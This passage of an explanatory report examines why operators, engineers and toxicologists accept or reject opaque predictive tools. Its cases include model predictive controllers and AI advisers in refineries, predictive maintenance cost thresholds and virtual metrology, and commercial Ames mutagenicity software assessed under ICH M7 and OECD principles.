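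McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* goes further, claiming that in some cases fewer than 10% of installed controllers are "activated or optimized". That wording could include controllers that are on but badly tuned. By contrast, the Norwegian oil company Statoil, which developed its own MPC expertise, lists "at least 99%" uptime in a lecture on its method, though this may be a target.

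None of these figures shows how often opacity was the reason. A controller may be off because an operator distrusts it, because a sensor has failed or because the unit is shut down. Uptime also does not reveal tightened limits, since a controller with no room to act can still count as on.

### Showing operators the limits

If operators reject controllers because they can't see why a controller makes a move, a better display should help. *The MPC elucidator* describes one that Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) designed after studying how operators monitor and adjust model predictive control (MPC). They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not support this work well. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduce some of these displays. One page has about 30 fields for a single temperature, and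 another is a grid of the effects of 11 variables on 15 outputs.

The new display, the Elucidator, gave each variable a small symbol that showed its current value against the operator's limits and the engineers' hard limits. The symbol changed when the value neared or passed a limit, and when a valve was fully open or closed. Other marks showed whether the optimiser was driving the variable up, down or back towards a resting value. In the paper machine example, an operator could have seen at a glance that the second section had no steam to spare.

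The Elucidator, a control-room display, explains a controller's behaviour without simplifying the controller or asking operators to learn the mathematics. Guerlain and colleagues argue that this design can improve understanding of how the automation works. But Elnawawi, whose display builds on the Elucidator, learned from industry partners that fewer plants had adopted the Elucidator than expected, even though users were consulted extensively during its design. We can't tell from this whether operators disliked it, because the managers who buy control-room software may have found a clearer display hard to justify.

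### AI advisers

Suppliers now offer AI tools that explain controllers or warn operators of trouble. AspenTech introduced its adviser, AVA, in 2022 for users of its MPC product, DMC3. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes a demonstration in which a user asks why a crude oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to one variable after another and ranks the results by how close they come to the target. This automates much of the search for the limit holding the unit back.

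Heiko Claussen, chief technologist for AI at AspenTech, which supplies AVA, said that a language model asked to explain a controller would just make something up. He said that AVA avoids this by basing its answers on engineering simulations, and that users can trace each option back to the simulation behind it.

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, was less convinced. He said that AI advisers often can't explain their conclusions, and that when there is no explanation "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. On this view, an operator could trust a tool to be usually right and still have a duty to reject it when nobody can explain its moves.

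Dow's own trial of AVA ended because specialists who tried the adviser on a couple of controllers felt that they learned little more from it than from AspenTech's existing tools. Dow has not given it to operators or less experienced support staff because the cost is too high for the value it currently delivers, so the people Ashcraft thinks would benefit most have not had the chance to accept or reject it. Ashcraft also worries that they might follow its advice too readily. A unit may be underperforming because of a blocked instrument or a fouled heat exchanger, and changing a setting without finding the cause could create trouble elsewhere.

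In *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) predict that operators will very likely switch off machine learning that comes without explanations, as they have done with some model predictive controllers. Most of them work for the automation company ABB, and they present this as a thesis that still needs testing. One apparent counterexample is the Big West refinery in Utah, where a neural network from the supplier Imubit controls parts of the plant directly. According to a supplier-reported account in the magazine PTQ (2025), the project began with a fairly simple model for one distillation tower. Staff could follow the model's moves, and the tower ran much better within a day or two, which gave them confidence in the technology. It is unclear whether they were persuaded by understanding the model or by its quick results.

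Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports a talk at Honeywell's user conference by Thomas Klein, a control engineer at the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Honeywell and TotalEnergies developed the pilot's AI tools together, so the results are not independent. They began the pilot in October 2024 on the coker, which turns heavy leftover oil into lighter products. The tools advise operators and do not move any valves.

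One model predicts dips in steam pressure, which can trip a compressor and shut down the plant. Klein said it gave operators 10 to 18 minutes more warning than before. That could be long enough to cut off steam to less important equipment. Operators had acted on at least two of its alerts, and Klein said they saw it as a valuable tool. Klein did not say how many alerts there had been or how many were false, so we can't work out the positive predictive value or the share that operators ignored. Two responses in about a year could mean that alerts were rare and staff followed them all, or that staff dismissed nearly all of them.

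Two other models in the pilot make a better comparison. One predicted the level in the drums where coke collects, and the other predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning. Klein put the accuracy of both at about 75%. The refinery dropped the drum model because when to switch drums also depends on things the model doesn't cover. It saw strong potential in the heater model, whose outputs closely matched the operators' experience. The two accuracy figures may not measure the same thing, but a model's usefulness for the decision seems to have mattered more than how much of its workings operators could see.

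### Experiments in simulated control rooms

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares volunteers who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with and without an AI adviser. The refinery reports don't make this comparison between similar operators. Of the 48 volunteers, mostly students, 25 had the adviser and 23 worked without it. Everyone dealt with the same three faults, including a loss of pressure control in a tank and a cooling problem that could overheat the reactor.

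The adviser combines two models. The first is a network of probabilities built from the plant's physical equations. It forecasts the next ten minutes, one minute at a time, and compares the expected costs of the possible actions. The second is a black-box neural network, trained by trial and error, that suggests an exact setting. The adviser uses that setting only if it falls within the range recommended by the first model, which is more interpretable. In one scenario, the first model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second suggested 5.6.

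Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged performance by how quickly participants reacted, made the right adjustment and cleared the alarm. They conclude that the adviser can improve performance, and say that it also reduces workload, but their questionnaire results give little support for the workload claim. Overall workload scores did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did scores for mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser, and one significant result out of seven could easily be due to chance.

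The adviser had a clearer effect on situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In questionnaires after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. But when the researchers interrupted the task with questions, the group with the adviser scored significantly lower overall, and particularly on monitoring the plant. They apparently did not notice that they were less aware of the plant's state. This does little harm while the advice is right, but an operator who has stopped following the plant is less able to spot a wrong recommendation.

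Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report on 47 participants in a similar simulation. Several researchers worked on both papers, which may share data. The findings on awareness are inconsistent, even within this paper. Abbas and colleagues say in the abstract that the adviser increased situational awareness, but in the introduction they warn of reduced awareness and over-reliance. The evidence for better performance is stronger. They cite an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a support system to choose the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

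These experiments compare advice with no advice, so they can't show whether people would have rejected the same advice without an explanation. Students in a simulator also have no real plant to protect and no years of experience to weigh against a recommendation, so they may be more willing than working operators to follow it.

Over-reliance does occur in real plants, though. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about two operators who ran the same type of unit with advanced control. When a fan belt broke on a cooler, the first operator knew that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, and adjusted the model to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. When the feed was cut on the second operator's unit, she could say only that the controller had done it. She left the controller on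 and accepted a loss of production that she couldn't explain.

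## Predicting machine failure and product quality in factories

The steam-pressure model at Port Arthur produced warnings, and operators decided how to respond. Many predictive models in factories are used the same way. Some indicate that a machine is likely to fail, which is called predictive maintenance. Others estimate a product's quality from the readings of the machine that made it, which chipmakers call virtual metrology. Someone has to decide whether a prediction justifies stopping a machine or skipping a measurement, and that depends on costs as well as accuracy.

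### From a sensor reading to a work order

A factory can repair a machine after it breaks, or service it at fixed intervals whether or not it needs attention. Predictive maintenance instead times the repair to the condition of the individual machine. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, divide the task into steps. For a pump with a worn bearing, they would run roughly as follows:

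1. Sensors record the pump's vibration and temperature.
2. Software compares the readings with the pump's own history or with similar pumps. A large departure from normal is an anomaly.
3. The software judges whether the anomaly is a fault, meaning that the pump is outside its permitted range. A pump may vibrate unusually just because it is moving a thicker liquid.
4. It locates the fault (the bearing, not the motor) and estimates how bad it is.
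5. It forecasts how long the bearing will last and alerts the maintenance staff if the time is short.

After a model predicts a failure, people have to arrange the repair. *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024) describes the usual sequence in Canadian mines. Someone enters the job in a work order. A planner checks the order, obtains the parts and works out how many people the job needs, and the machine then gets a slot in the garage. Even when the warning is correct, the response can be held up at any of these steps. Repairing a wind turbine, for example, takes a spare part, transport, available technicians and suitable weather. Pashami and colleagues argue that a system's success depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what operators do in response. They offer no measurements to support this, but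 it fits the hospital cases, where an accurate score was of little use if nobody knew whom to call.

### Estimating a measurement nobody takes

Chip factories deposit thin films on silicon wafers, and each film has to be the right thickness. Measuring the thickness takes time and expensive equipment. In virtual metrology, a model estimates the thickness from the machine's readings during processing, such as pressure, temperature and gas flow. Engineers train the model on the readings and measured thicknesses from earlier wafers.

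*2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious version, in which the model also estimates its own uncertainty and a real measurement is taken when that uncertainty is too high. Suppose a film must be between 97 and 103 nanometres thick. If the model estimates 101, give or take 1, the wafer continues, but if the margin is 4, the wafer is measured and the result also helps to update the model.

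### When a warning is worth acting on

An engineer who receives a failure warning can stop the machine now or let it run. In the simplest case, stopping is better if

probability of failure × cost of failure > cost of the stoppage

Suppose a breakdown would cost $200,000 in damage and lost production, while a planned stop costs $10,000. The expected loss from a breakdown equals the cost of a planned stop when the probability of a breakdown is 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%.

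| Chance of failure before the next scheduled shutdown | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of stopping now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4,000 | $10,000 | Wait |
| 5% | $10,000 | $10,000 | Either |
| 12% | $24,000 | $10,000 | Stop |

At a 12% chance of failure, the engineer should stop the pump even though it would have survived 88 times out of 100. The policy is sound, but a crew that follows it will often open up machines that would have kept running, and may see these stops as false alarms.

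The rule assumes that the repair prevents the failure. If the crew finds and fixes the right part only half the time, a stop prevents only half of the failures, and the threshold doubles to 10%. An explanation that points to the right part is therefore worth money, whether or not it makes anyone trust the model more. Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, warn that in transport an imprecise explanation can lead a maintenance team to leave the faulty component in place. They add that one popular explanation method can explain nearly identical readings differently, which may confuse a maintenance manager.

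With real costs, the failure probability that justifies acting can be very low. A 2024 data competition used records from 33,641 Scania trucks and scored each mistake by its cost. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) reproduces the scale, on which a needless alarm costs 7 to 10 and a missed failure costs 200 to 500. At those costs, a truck is worth calling in when its probability of failure is roughly 2% to 3.5%.

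A model also adds less when checks are cheap and failures are expensive. The best type of model that Dimidov and colleagues tried had an average total cost of about 38,800 on 5,045 test trucks, or 7.7 per truck. Labelling every truck as close to failure, which means calling in the whole fleet, would have cost at most 10 per truck without a model. The model therefore saved at most 23%.

Some monitors raise too many false alarms to be useful. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems to be failing at its task. In one set of tests, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but its alarms were worth acting on only if the false-alarm rate stayed below about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%, and even the nominal rate of 5% that the researchers had set was too high.

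### Why a supplier's score may not be enough

The act-or-wait rule needs a probability, and many monitoring models don't produce one. According to Pashami and colleagues, an anomaly score measures how abnormal a machine's readings are. A score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance of failure.

Two factories using the same product can have different failure rates at the same score. At the first, 2% of the machines that score 80 might fail within a month, and at the second, 12%. The AUC could still be identical, because the scores may rank the machines equally well at both sites. With the costs above, the first factory should wait and the second should stop the machine, although their engineers see the same score. Publishing the formula would not solve this, because the engineers would still need to know how often machines with that score fail. Well-calibrated probabilities would help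 them more, even if the supplier kept the formula secret.

A factory can try to convert the scores into failure rates itself. Suppose its records show 200 scores of about 80, nine of which were followed by a failure within a month. That is 4.5%, just under the threshold. But with only nine failures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, so the factory still can't tell whether to stop the machine. Lee and colleagues say that failures are rare, costly to capture and often undocumented, so many factories will have even less data. A supplier with many customers can pool far more failures, although models trained on one production line often perform worse on another.

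Parallel running is the obvious way to build such a record, but it is much easier for virtual metrology than for failure prediction. A chip factory can keep measuring wafers as before and compare each measurement with the model's estimate. To check a failure warning, a factory would have to leave the machine running and see whether it broke. Once a crew replaces the suspect bearing, nobody can find out whether it would have failed when predicted, and inspecting it for wear gives only a partial answer.

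Accuracy figures from someone else's test are a poor substitute for testing a product in the factory that will use it. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to raise alarms about industrial machines. On a set of annotated cases, it gave meaningful alarms 75% of the time. Its developers call this considerably better than existing systems, but acknowledge that existing systems would probably do better on a test with such frequent faults. In a second test, on mostly healthy signals, the prototype gave one false alarm in 20 trials. If that 5% rate held in a factory that checked 100 healthy machines a day, staff would get about five false alarms daily.

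### What four engineers at Infineon asked for

For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon for about 15 minutes each. Two were process engineers, who keep production running, and two were development engineers, who work on new processes. The company had an AI tool, but one participant said that "it is not used in daily work". For routine monitoring, the engineers relied on conventional statistics and manual checks.

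The engineers thought AI could replace some routine measurements, but they set conditions for relying on it. One would first run it alongside the existing procedure and compare the results. Others wanted defined limits, outside validation and an email when the system needed checking again. They asked for confidence scores and an indication of whether the model had enough data for each case. They also wanted it to recognise maintenance work, process changes and new products. If a prediction caused a loss, people would have to answer for it, and management should decide in advance who would be responsible.

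The two roles wanted different explanations. The process engineers wanted to know what was wrong and where to look, and did not want to learn how the model worked. The development engineers wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm and a way to ask what would happen if they changed a setting.

Mević and Krivić conclude that explainability is a precondition for adoption. All four engineers called it essential, but the interviewer had asked whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions, and most people would say yes to that. The engineers also gave reasons for trust that don't depend on explanations. One said that confidence could come from a system that had predicted correctly "over several years", and the group also named lower scrap rates.

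About an hour of conversation at one company can show that some engineers hold these views, but not how common they are. With two people in each role, the contrast between roles could easily reflect individual differences. The conversation also doesn't explain why the company's tool went unused. Participants spoke of AI projects they knew about but had not engaged with, so they were predicting what would win their trust, not describing a tool they had tried and rejected. One of the two researchers, Mević, is also affiliated with Infineon, which may have affected what the engineers were willing to say.

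### The Ericsson survey

A larger survey has a similar weakness. Shahedi, Khouzam and colleagues (2025), in *From Technical Excellence to Practical Adoption*, spent a year with the telecoms company Ericsson in Montréal developing a tool that analyses traces, which are detailed records of what a software system did. The tool looks for faults in software, not physical machines, but its users face the same choice about relying on an automatic diagnosis. The researchers also surveyed 40 people in industry and academia:

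- 77.5% named quality and trust in results as a main factor in adopting a tool.
- 75% named the learning curve and the expertise required.
- 55% named integration with existing tools.
- 67.5% preferred semi-automated analysis under the user's control, and 20% preferred full automation.
- 85% said they were likely to try the new tool.

These answers don't establish that people trust and adopt explainable tools more than black boxes, though Shahedi and colleagues treat them as confirmation. "Quality and trust in results" combines accuracy with trust, so someone who cared only about correct answers would have ticked it. Respondents could also want control without wanting an explanation, just as a driver can control a car without knowing how the engine works. Ten of the 40 respondents were students or researchers, and the team recruited through its own contacts.

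The main gap in the evidence is what people did afterwards. The researchers say company policies kept them from collecting comprehensive figures on use, so they relied mostly on feedback and signs of satisfaction. People can easily say they would try a tool without going on to use it, and the 85% figure doesn't show how many people were still using it a month later.

### Mine planners and a simulated prediction

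Robatto Simard and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour. They asked nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines to plan a week's maintenance for an invented fleet of 17 machines. Each expert did this twice, once with ordinary scheduled maintenance and once with a prototype that suggested which machines and jobs to put first. For each machine, it also showed the remaining life in engine hours and a confidence score. The researchers had written these predictions in advance, without a working model, and made them reliable.

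Seven of the nine experts followed the suggestions without questioning them. On a questionnaire about willingness to rely on the system, the average score was 4.83 out of 7. The researchers then showed the experts four levels of explanation and asked them to rank these:

1. the remaining life alone
2. the remaining life with a confidence score
3. both of these with a recommendation in plain English
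4. all of this with a graph of the likely remaining life and a timeline.

Six experts ranked the graph first. Seven ranked the second level third, saying it lacked the information needed for a sound decision, although they had just used it to plan the week. Most of the experts had therefore relied on predictions whose explanation they later called inadequate.

The graph might still improve decisions, because a planner can read a probability from it. Suppose a loader's expected remaining life is 300 hours, with a standard deviation of 100 hours. The chance that it fails before a free garage slot 100 hours away is about 2%, and the chance that it fails before one 200 hours away is about 16%. A planner who accepts at most a 5% risk can wait for the earlier slot but not the later one. From the figure of 300 hours alone, both would look safe. But two participants found the graph hard to understand,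 and nobody tested whether it led to better schedules.

The experts also had little reason to resist, because a bad schedule in the exercise could not stop a real mine and they did not have to find parts or mechanics. The researchers don't report what would have happened if the predictions had been wrong, so the result could reflect sensible trust or over-reliance.

The engineers and planners in the Infineon, Ericsson and mining studies say fairly consistently that they want explanations, stated limits and control. None of the three studies tested whether changing the explanation changed how people acted. None tested a closed commercial product either, so they provide very little evidence about secrecy.

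### Whether people act on the warnings

*Military Readiness* (2022), an independent report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the military services were piloting predictive maintenance on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts, 20 years after the Pentagon issued its first policy on the subject. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) lists the reasons given in the audit, which include weak oversight, a lack of concrete objectives and little support among rank-and-file maintainers. Maintainers' reluctance may include distrust of the models, but an organisation that sets no targets for using forecasts would probably make little use of them even if everyone understood how they worked. Armed forces also differ from factories, which lose money every hour that a production line stands still.

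Robatto Simard and colleagues report that companies use their maintenance management systems mostly as databases, because the systems are hard to use and support decisions poorly. One mine in Québec had written three programs to do what its purchased system did not, including one to create the maintenance schedule. The researchers mention the black-box nature of these products as one complaint, alongside complexity and unfriendly design. A planner who can't get a schedule out of the software has a good reason to work around it, whether or not the software is opaque.

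The manufacturing roadmap does not make clear how widely AI has been adopted. One chapter says that AI is "pervasively deployed" in manufacturing, while another says that data-driven methods have seen limited adoption. Both could be true if many companies have a model somewhere but few use one routinely. A third chapter, by staff of the World Economic Forum, says that many firms remain stuck in isolated pilots. It also reports that AI often improves costs, production times or defect rates by more than 50%, but it cites the Forum's own network of showcase factories, which is not a representative sample.

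### Missing descriptions and certification

Lee and colleagues list opaque models among the obstacles to wider use, but they give as much attention to the data. Factory records are often noisy, incomplete or lacking in context. For example, a log may show a sharp fall in a pump's vibration but not that a technician had replaced the bearing. A model trained on that log could learn that worn pumps sometimes recover by themselves. The Infineon engineers asked for a system that recognises maintenance and process changes, which would address the same problem.

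A supplier cannot fix this by being more open, because the customer holds the maintenance records. The supplier may not know what happened to the pump, and the factory, which does, doesn't know how the model uses that history. A useful model card for a factory would therefore have to list the events the customer needs to record and explain how the supplier trained and tested the model.

In the roadmap's chapter on trustworthy AI, Cohen and Huan argue that trust in high-risk manufacturing also depends on whether a system can be certified and insured. They report growing interest in outside certification, properly described shared test data, and standard measures of performance. An outside certifier could examine a model in confidence, which would protect the supplier's formula and give customers evidence beyond the supplier's own claims.

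A certificate would have to list the machines and the period it covered. An engineer deciding whether to stop a pump would benefit most from certification that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

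## Commercial toxicity prediction in drug safety

Doubtful predictions are easier to check in drug safety than in a factory. Toxicologists at drug companies use commercial software to predict whether a chemical causes mutations, and they can often run a laboratory test if they doubt a prediction. Since 2014, international guidance has let companies submit these predictions to regulators instead of test results, even when the supplier keeps the algorithm or training data secret.

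Most of these predictions concern impurities. A finished drug contains traces of the chemicals used to make it, along with its own breakdown products. Some of these can cause mutations, permanent changes in DNA that can lead to cancer. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025) explains that many impurities are too scarce or unstable for anyone to collect enough for a laboratory test. However, their structure is often known, and the software needs only the structure to make a prediction.

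### Predicting a laboratory result from a structure

The software predicts the outcome of the Ames test. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* describes the test, which uses bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them making histidine, a nutrient they need. If a chemical causes mutations, some of the bacteria regain the ability to make it and multiply into colonies that a technician can count. Laboratories run the test with and without an extract of rat liver, because some chemicals cause mutations only after the body processes them.

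A (quantitative) structure-activity relationship model, or (Q)SAR, links features of a molecule to a toxicity result, such as the outcome of an Ames test for mutagenicity. For an expert-rule product, specialists list structural alerts, which are groups of atoms known to react with DNA, such as the small, strained ring in an epoxide. A statistical product instead learns from thousands of past Ames results which fragments or properties tend to go with a positive test.

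Lhasa Limited, in Leeds, sells a rule-based product, Derek Nexus, and a statistical one, Sarah Nexus. MultiCASE, in Ohio, offers both types in its CASE Ultra software. Leadscope, now part of the software company Instem, also offers both. Honma counts more than twenty commercial and public tools for predicting Ames results.

Rule-based models are easier to follow than statistical ones. A chemist can understand a warning about an epoxide even if the supplier keeps the exact rule secret, but may not be able to understand a statistical model that combines hundreds of molecular properties.

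### What a negative prediction lets a company skip

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical requirements for medicines, issued its M7 guideline on mutagenic impurities in 2014 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. Honma describes the procedure for an impurity:

1. The company looks for existing laboratory data on the impurity.
2. If it finds none, it runs one expert-rule model and one statistical model.
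3. If both are negative, the company can treat the chemical as an ordinary impurity and skip the Ames test.
4. If the models indicate a mutagen, the company either limits patients' intake or runs the Ames test to find out.
5. If the models disagree or give no clear answer, the company needs an expert review, further justification or a test.

For a drug that people take for life, the usual limit on a mutagenic impurity is 1.5 micrograms a day, which should keep the added lifetime risk of cancer below 1 in 100,000. For treatment lasting up to a month, the limit is 120 micrograms a day. Some families of chemicals, such as nitrosamines, need much stricter limits. The limit for NDMA, the nitrosamine that led to worldwide recalls of the blood-pressure drug valsartan in 2018, is 0.0959 micrograms a day.

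A false positive leads the company to run a test or purify the drug further, but a false negative can expose patients to a mutagen. After two negative predictions, the ordinary rules on impurities call for more genetic toxicity tests only if patients would take over 1 milligram of the impurity a day, more than 600 times the daily limit for lifetime exposure to a mutagen. This is why the guideline calls for two models. Instem's *Mutagenicity Assessment Under ICH M7* describes them as independent lines of evidence based on different scientific principles.

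### Five principles and a secret algorithm

ICH endorses no particular product. It expects models to follow five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 countries, agreed in 2004. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) restates them. A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning a precise statement of what it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
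3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its training data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new chemicals
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The second principle is meant to let other people reproduce a model's predictions. OECD notes that an assessor can check this even if the supplier has not fully disclosed the algorithm, by entering the same molecule into the same version of the software and seeing whether the answer matches. It leaves regulators to decide when this is good enough. It makes a similar allowance for training data that suppliers withhold for commercial reasons, although assessors should still have enough information to judge the data's quality.

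Rerunning the software catches typing errors, undisclosed settings and invented results, but not mistakes in the model, which produce the same wrong answer every time. To find those mistakes, someone has to compare the predictions with laboratory results.

### Which molecules a model can handle

The applicability domain is the range of molecules for which a model predicts with a given reliability. OECD does not prescribe a way of defining it. For models that use numerical properties, called descriptors, a common measure is leverage:

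h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is a table with one row per training molecule, and x is the new molecule's row, written as a column. Each row holds a 1, for the model's constant term, followed by the molecule's descriptors. The higher the leverage h, the further the new molecule lies from the bulk of the training data.

Suppose a model has one descriptor, a score for how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Its builders trained it on ten molecules, two each with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. XᵀX is then a two-by-two table with 10 and 30 in its first row and 30 and 110 in its second. For a new molecule with score d, the formula simplifies to

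h = 1/10 + (d − 3)²/20

where 3 is the average training score and 20 is the sum of the squared distances from that average. A common rule of thumb is to distrust a prediction when h exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of columns in X and n is the number of training molecules. In this case the cut-off is 3 × 2 / 10 = 0.6.

| Score of new molecule | Leverage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Inside the domain |
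| 5 | 0.30 | Inside the domain |
| 8 | 1.35 | Outside the domain |

A customer can check a leverage figure using XᵀX, without seeing the training molecules. The supplier in this example could publish the numbers 10, 30 and 110 without revealing any individual chemical. A supplier can therefore state a model's limits and still protect its data. If the supplier publishes nothing, the customer has to accept the software's own result, although the OECD says assessors should be able to verify it independently.

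Leverage can miss an unfamiliar molecule, because a chemical with an ordinary fat-solubility score may contain a group of atoms absent from the model's training data. Expert-rule products have a related weakness, because finding no alert may mean that the molecule is harmless or that nobody has written the relevant rule. The OECD therefore advises particular care with negative predictions from such models when a molecule has unfamiliar features.

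### Judging one prediction at a time

Even a valid model can make an unacceptable prediction, so the 2023 framework added four principles for individual predictions. The input should be correct, the substance should be inside the applicability domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the result should suit the regulatory purpose. A regulator works through a checklist and rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. One item is how well the model predicts similar chemicals that a laboratory has already tested, which is a better guide to the reliability of a given prediction than average performance over thousands of unrelated molecules.

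In 2024, a second edition of OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* added a standard form for reporting results that combine several predictions, as ICH M7 requires. OECD's *Progress report February 2024* lists further steps under discussion, including an update of its 2007 guidance on validating models. The 2023 framework left open how to measure a model's accuracy on new chemicals, because its experts found no scientific consensus.

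### Tests on chemicals the builders had not seen

Suppliers' accuracy figures can be too high if the test chemicals resemble the training chemicals. Researchers at the drug company Roche tested four tools and found that they caught 65% to 85% of mutagens in public data, but only 17% to 43% of those among Roche's own confidential chemicals.

Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences was able to run a much larger test because Japanese law requires companies to report Ames results for new industrial chemicals. Most of these results are confidential. *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity* (Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2019) describes the test, the first Ames/QSAR International Challenge Project, which ran from 2014 to 2017. Twelve suppliers entered 17 tools. In each of three rounds, they received about 4,000 structures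 and sent back predictions. The institute scored the predictions, then released the laboratory results to the suppliers, who could use them to improve their models before the next round.

The project covered 12,140 chemicals, of which 14.5% were mutagens. At least 85% of the chemicals had no Ames result in public databases or the suppliers' own, according to one of the suppliers. The average tool caught 57% of mutagens in the first round, 58% in the second and 57% in the third. Average specificity was 78%, 84% and 80%. These are the third-round results for the main commercial products:

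| Product | Type | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictions that were correct | Chemicals it could classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Nexus | Rules | 54.7% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Sarah Nexus | Statistical | 60.5% | 78.1% | 92.6% | 79.5% |
| CASE Ultra | Rules | 65.5% | 74.5% | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| CASE Ultra | Statistical | 50.6% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 85.9% |
| Leadscope | Rules | 55.5% | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% |
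| Leadscope | Statistical | 59.6% | 83.6% | 92.9% | 87.3% |

The fifth column looks reassuring partly because mutagens are rare. In this round, 14.3% of all the chemicals were mutagens, as were 8.3% of those that Derek Nexus predicted to be negative. A negative prediction therefore reduced the risk by less than half.

A second negative result should lower the risk that a chemical is a mutagen, by an amount that depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If Derek Nexus and Sarah Nexus erred independently, together they would miss 18% of mutagens (0.453 × 0.395) and wrongly flag 35% of non-mutagens. About 4% of the chemicals with two negatives would be mutagens. If the models tended to miss the same mutagens, that share would stay closer to 8%.

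The tools share some blind spots. Across the three rounds, 18 of the 672 strongest mutagens were missed by every tool. The average tool caught about 70% of strong mutagens, so 17 such tools with independent errors would together have missed almost none. Part of the overlap may come from faulty laboratory results, since experts suspected that some samples tested positive only because of impurities.

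Honma and colleagues conclude that the project considerably improved all the tools. Average sensitivity hardly changed, which they suggest is because the last round contained larger and more unusual molecules. A comparison on the same third-round chemicals supports their conclusion. Sarah Nexus caught 44.0% of the mutagens without the project's data and 60.5% after Lhasa had added the results of the first two rounds, while its specificity fell from 82.3% to 78.1%. The test was fair because the data had been confidential before they were shared with suppliers.

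### The second challenge

*Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity* (Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2023) covers the second project, which ran from 2020 to 2022 with 21 teams, many of them from universities, and 1,589 new chemicals. The teams' chosen models caught 46.3% of mutagens on average, with a specificity of 87.5%. Those of the nine teams that had also entered the first project caught 56.2%, with a specificity of 83.9%. Furuhama and colleagues attribute the higher sensitivity to having taken part twice, but most of the returning teams were established suppliers that might have done better anyway.

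One entry, a rule-based model from Bourgas University in Bulgaria, identified 58.0% of the mutagens within its applicability domain, with a specificity of 88.6%. When it had to classify every chemical, its sensitivity fell to 52.1% and its specificity to 83.0%. But the domain covered only 36% of the chemicals, so a company relying on it would have needed another way to assess the rest.

Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, reanalysed 109 sets of results from both projects and found that models that classified fewer chemicals tended to score better. After Uesawa adjusted for this, the best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. That model and the next three came from Uesawa's own university. The best model took a majority vote among nine models that combined several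 kinds of machine learning, so its predictions would be very hard to explain.

Uesawa also points out that a program that labelled every chemical harmless would have been 85.5% accurate in the first project. This undermines the popular argument that the software's accuracy nearly matches the repeatability of the Ames test. Laboratories repeating the test agree about 85% of the time, and Honma puts the average accuracy of many improved tools at about 85%. Average accuracy in the two projects was lower, at 75% to 81%.

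Some apparent errors by the software are errors in the data. Before the second project, experts reread 1,565 of the laboratory reports and changed the classification of 60 chemicals. In another study, 18 chemicals from a reactive family had tested positive in one solvent, but 15 of them tested negative in another. A toxicologist who disagrees with a prediction therefore has reason to check the laboratory record as well as the model.

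### How much expert review adds

Expert review can correct some of the software's mistakes. The reviewer might look up laboratory results for similar molecules, or consider whether a nearby group of atoms would stop the flagged part of the molecule from reacting with DNA. If the impurity closely resembles the drug, and the drug has tested negative, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic.

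*Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* (Sutter, Amberg and colleagues, 2013) compared results from two surveys of American and European drug companies. Most companies relied mainly on an expert-rule system. In every company, at least 78% of the system's negative predictions were correct, and expert review often raised the figure above 90%.

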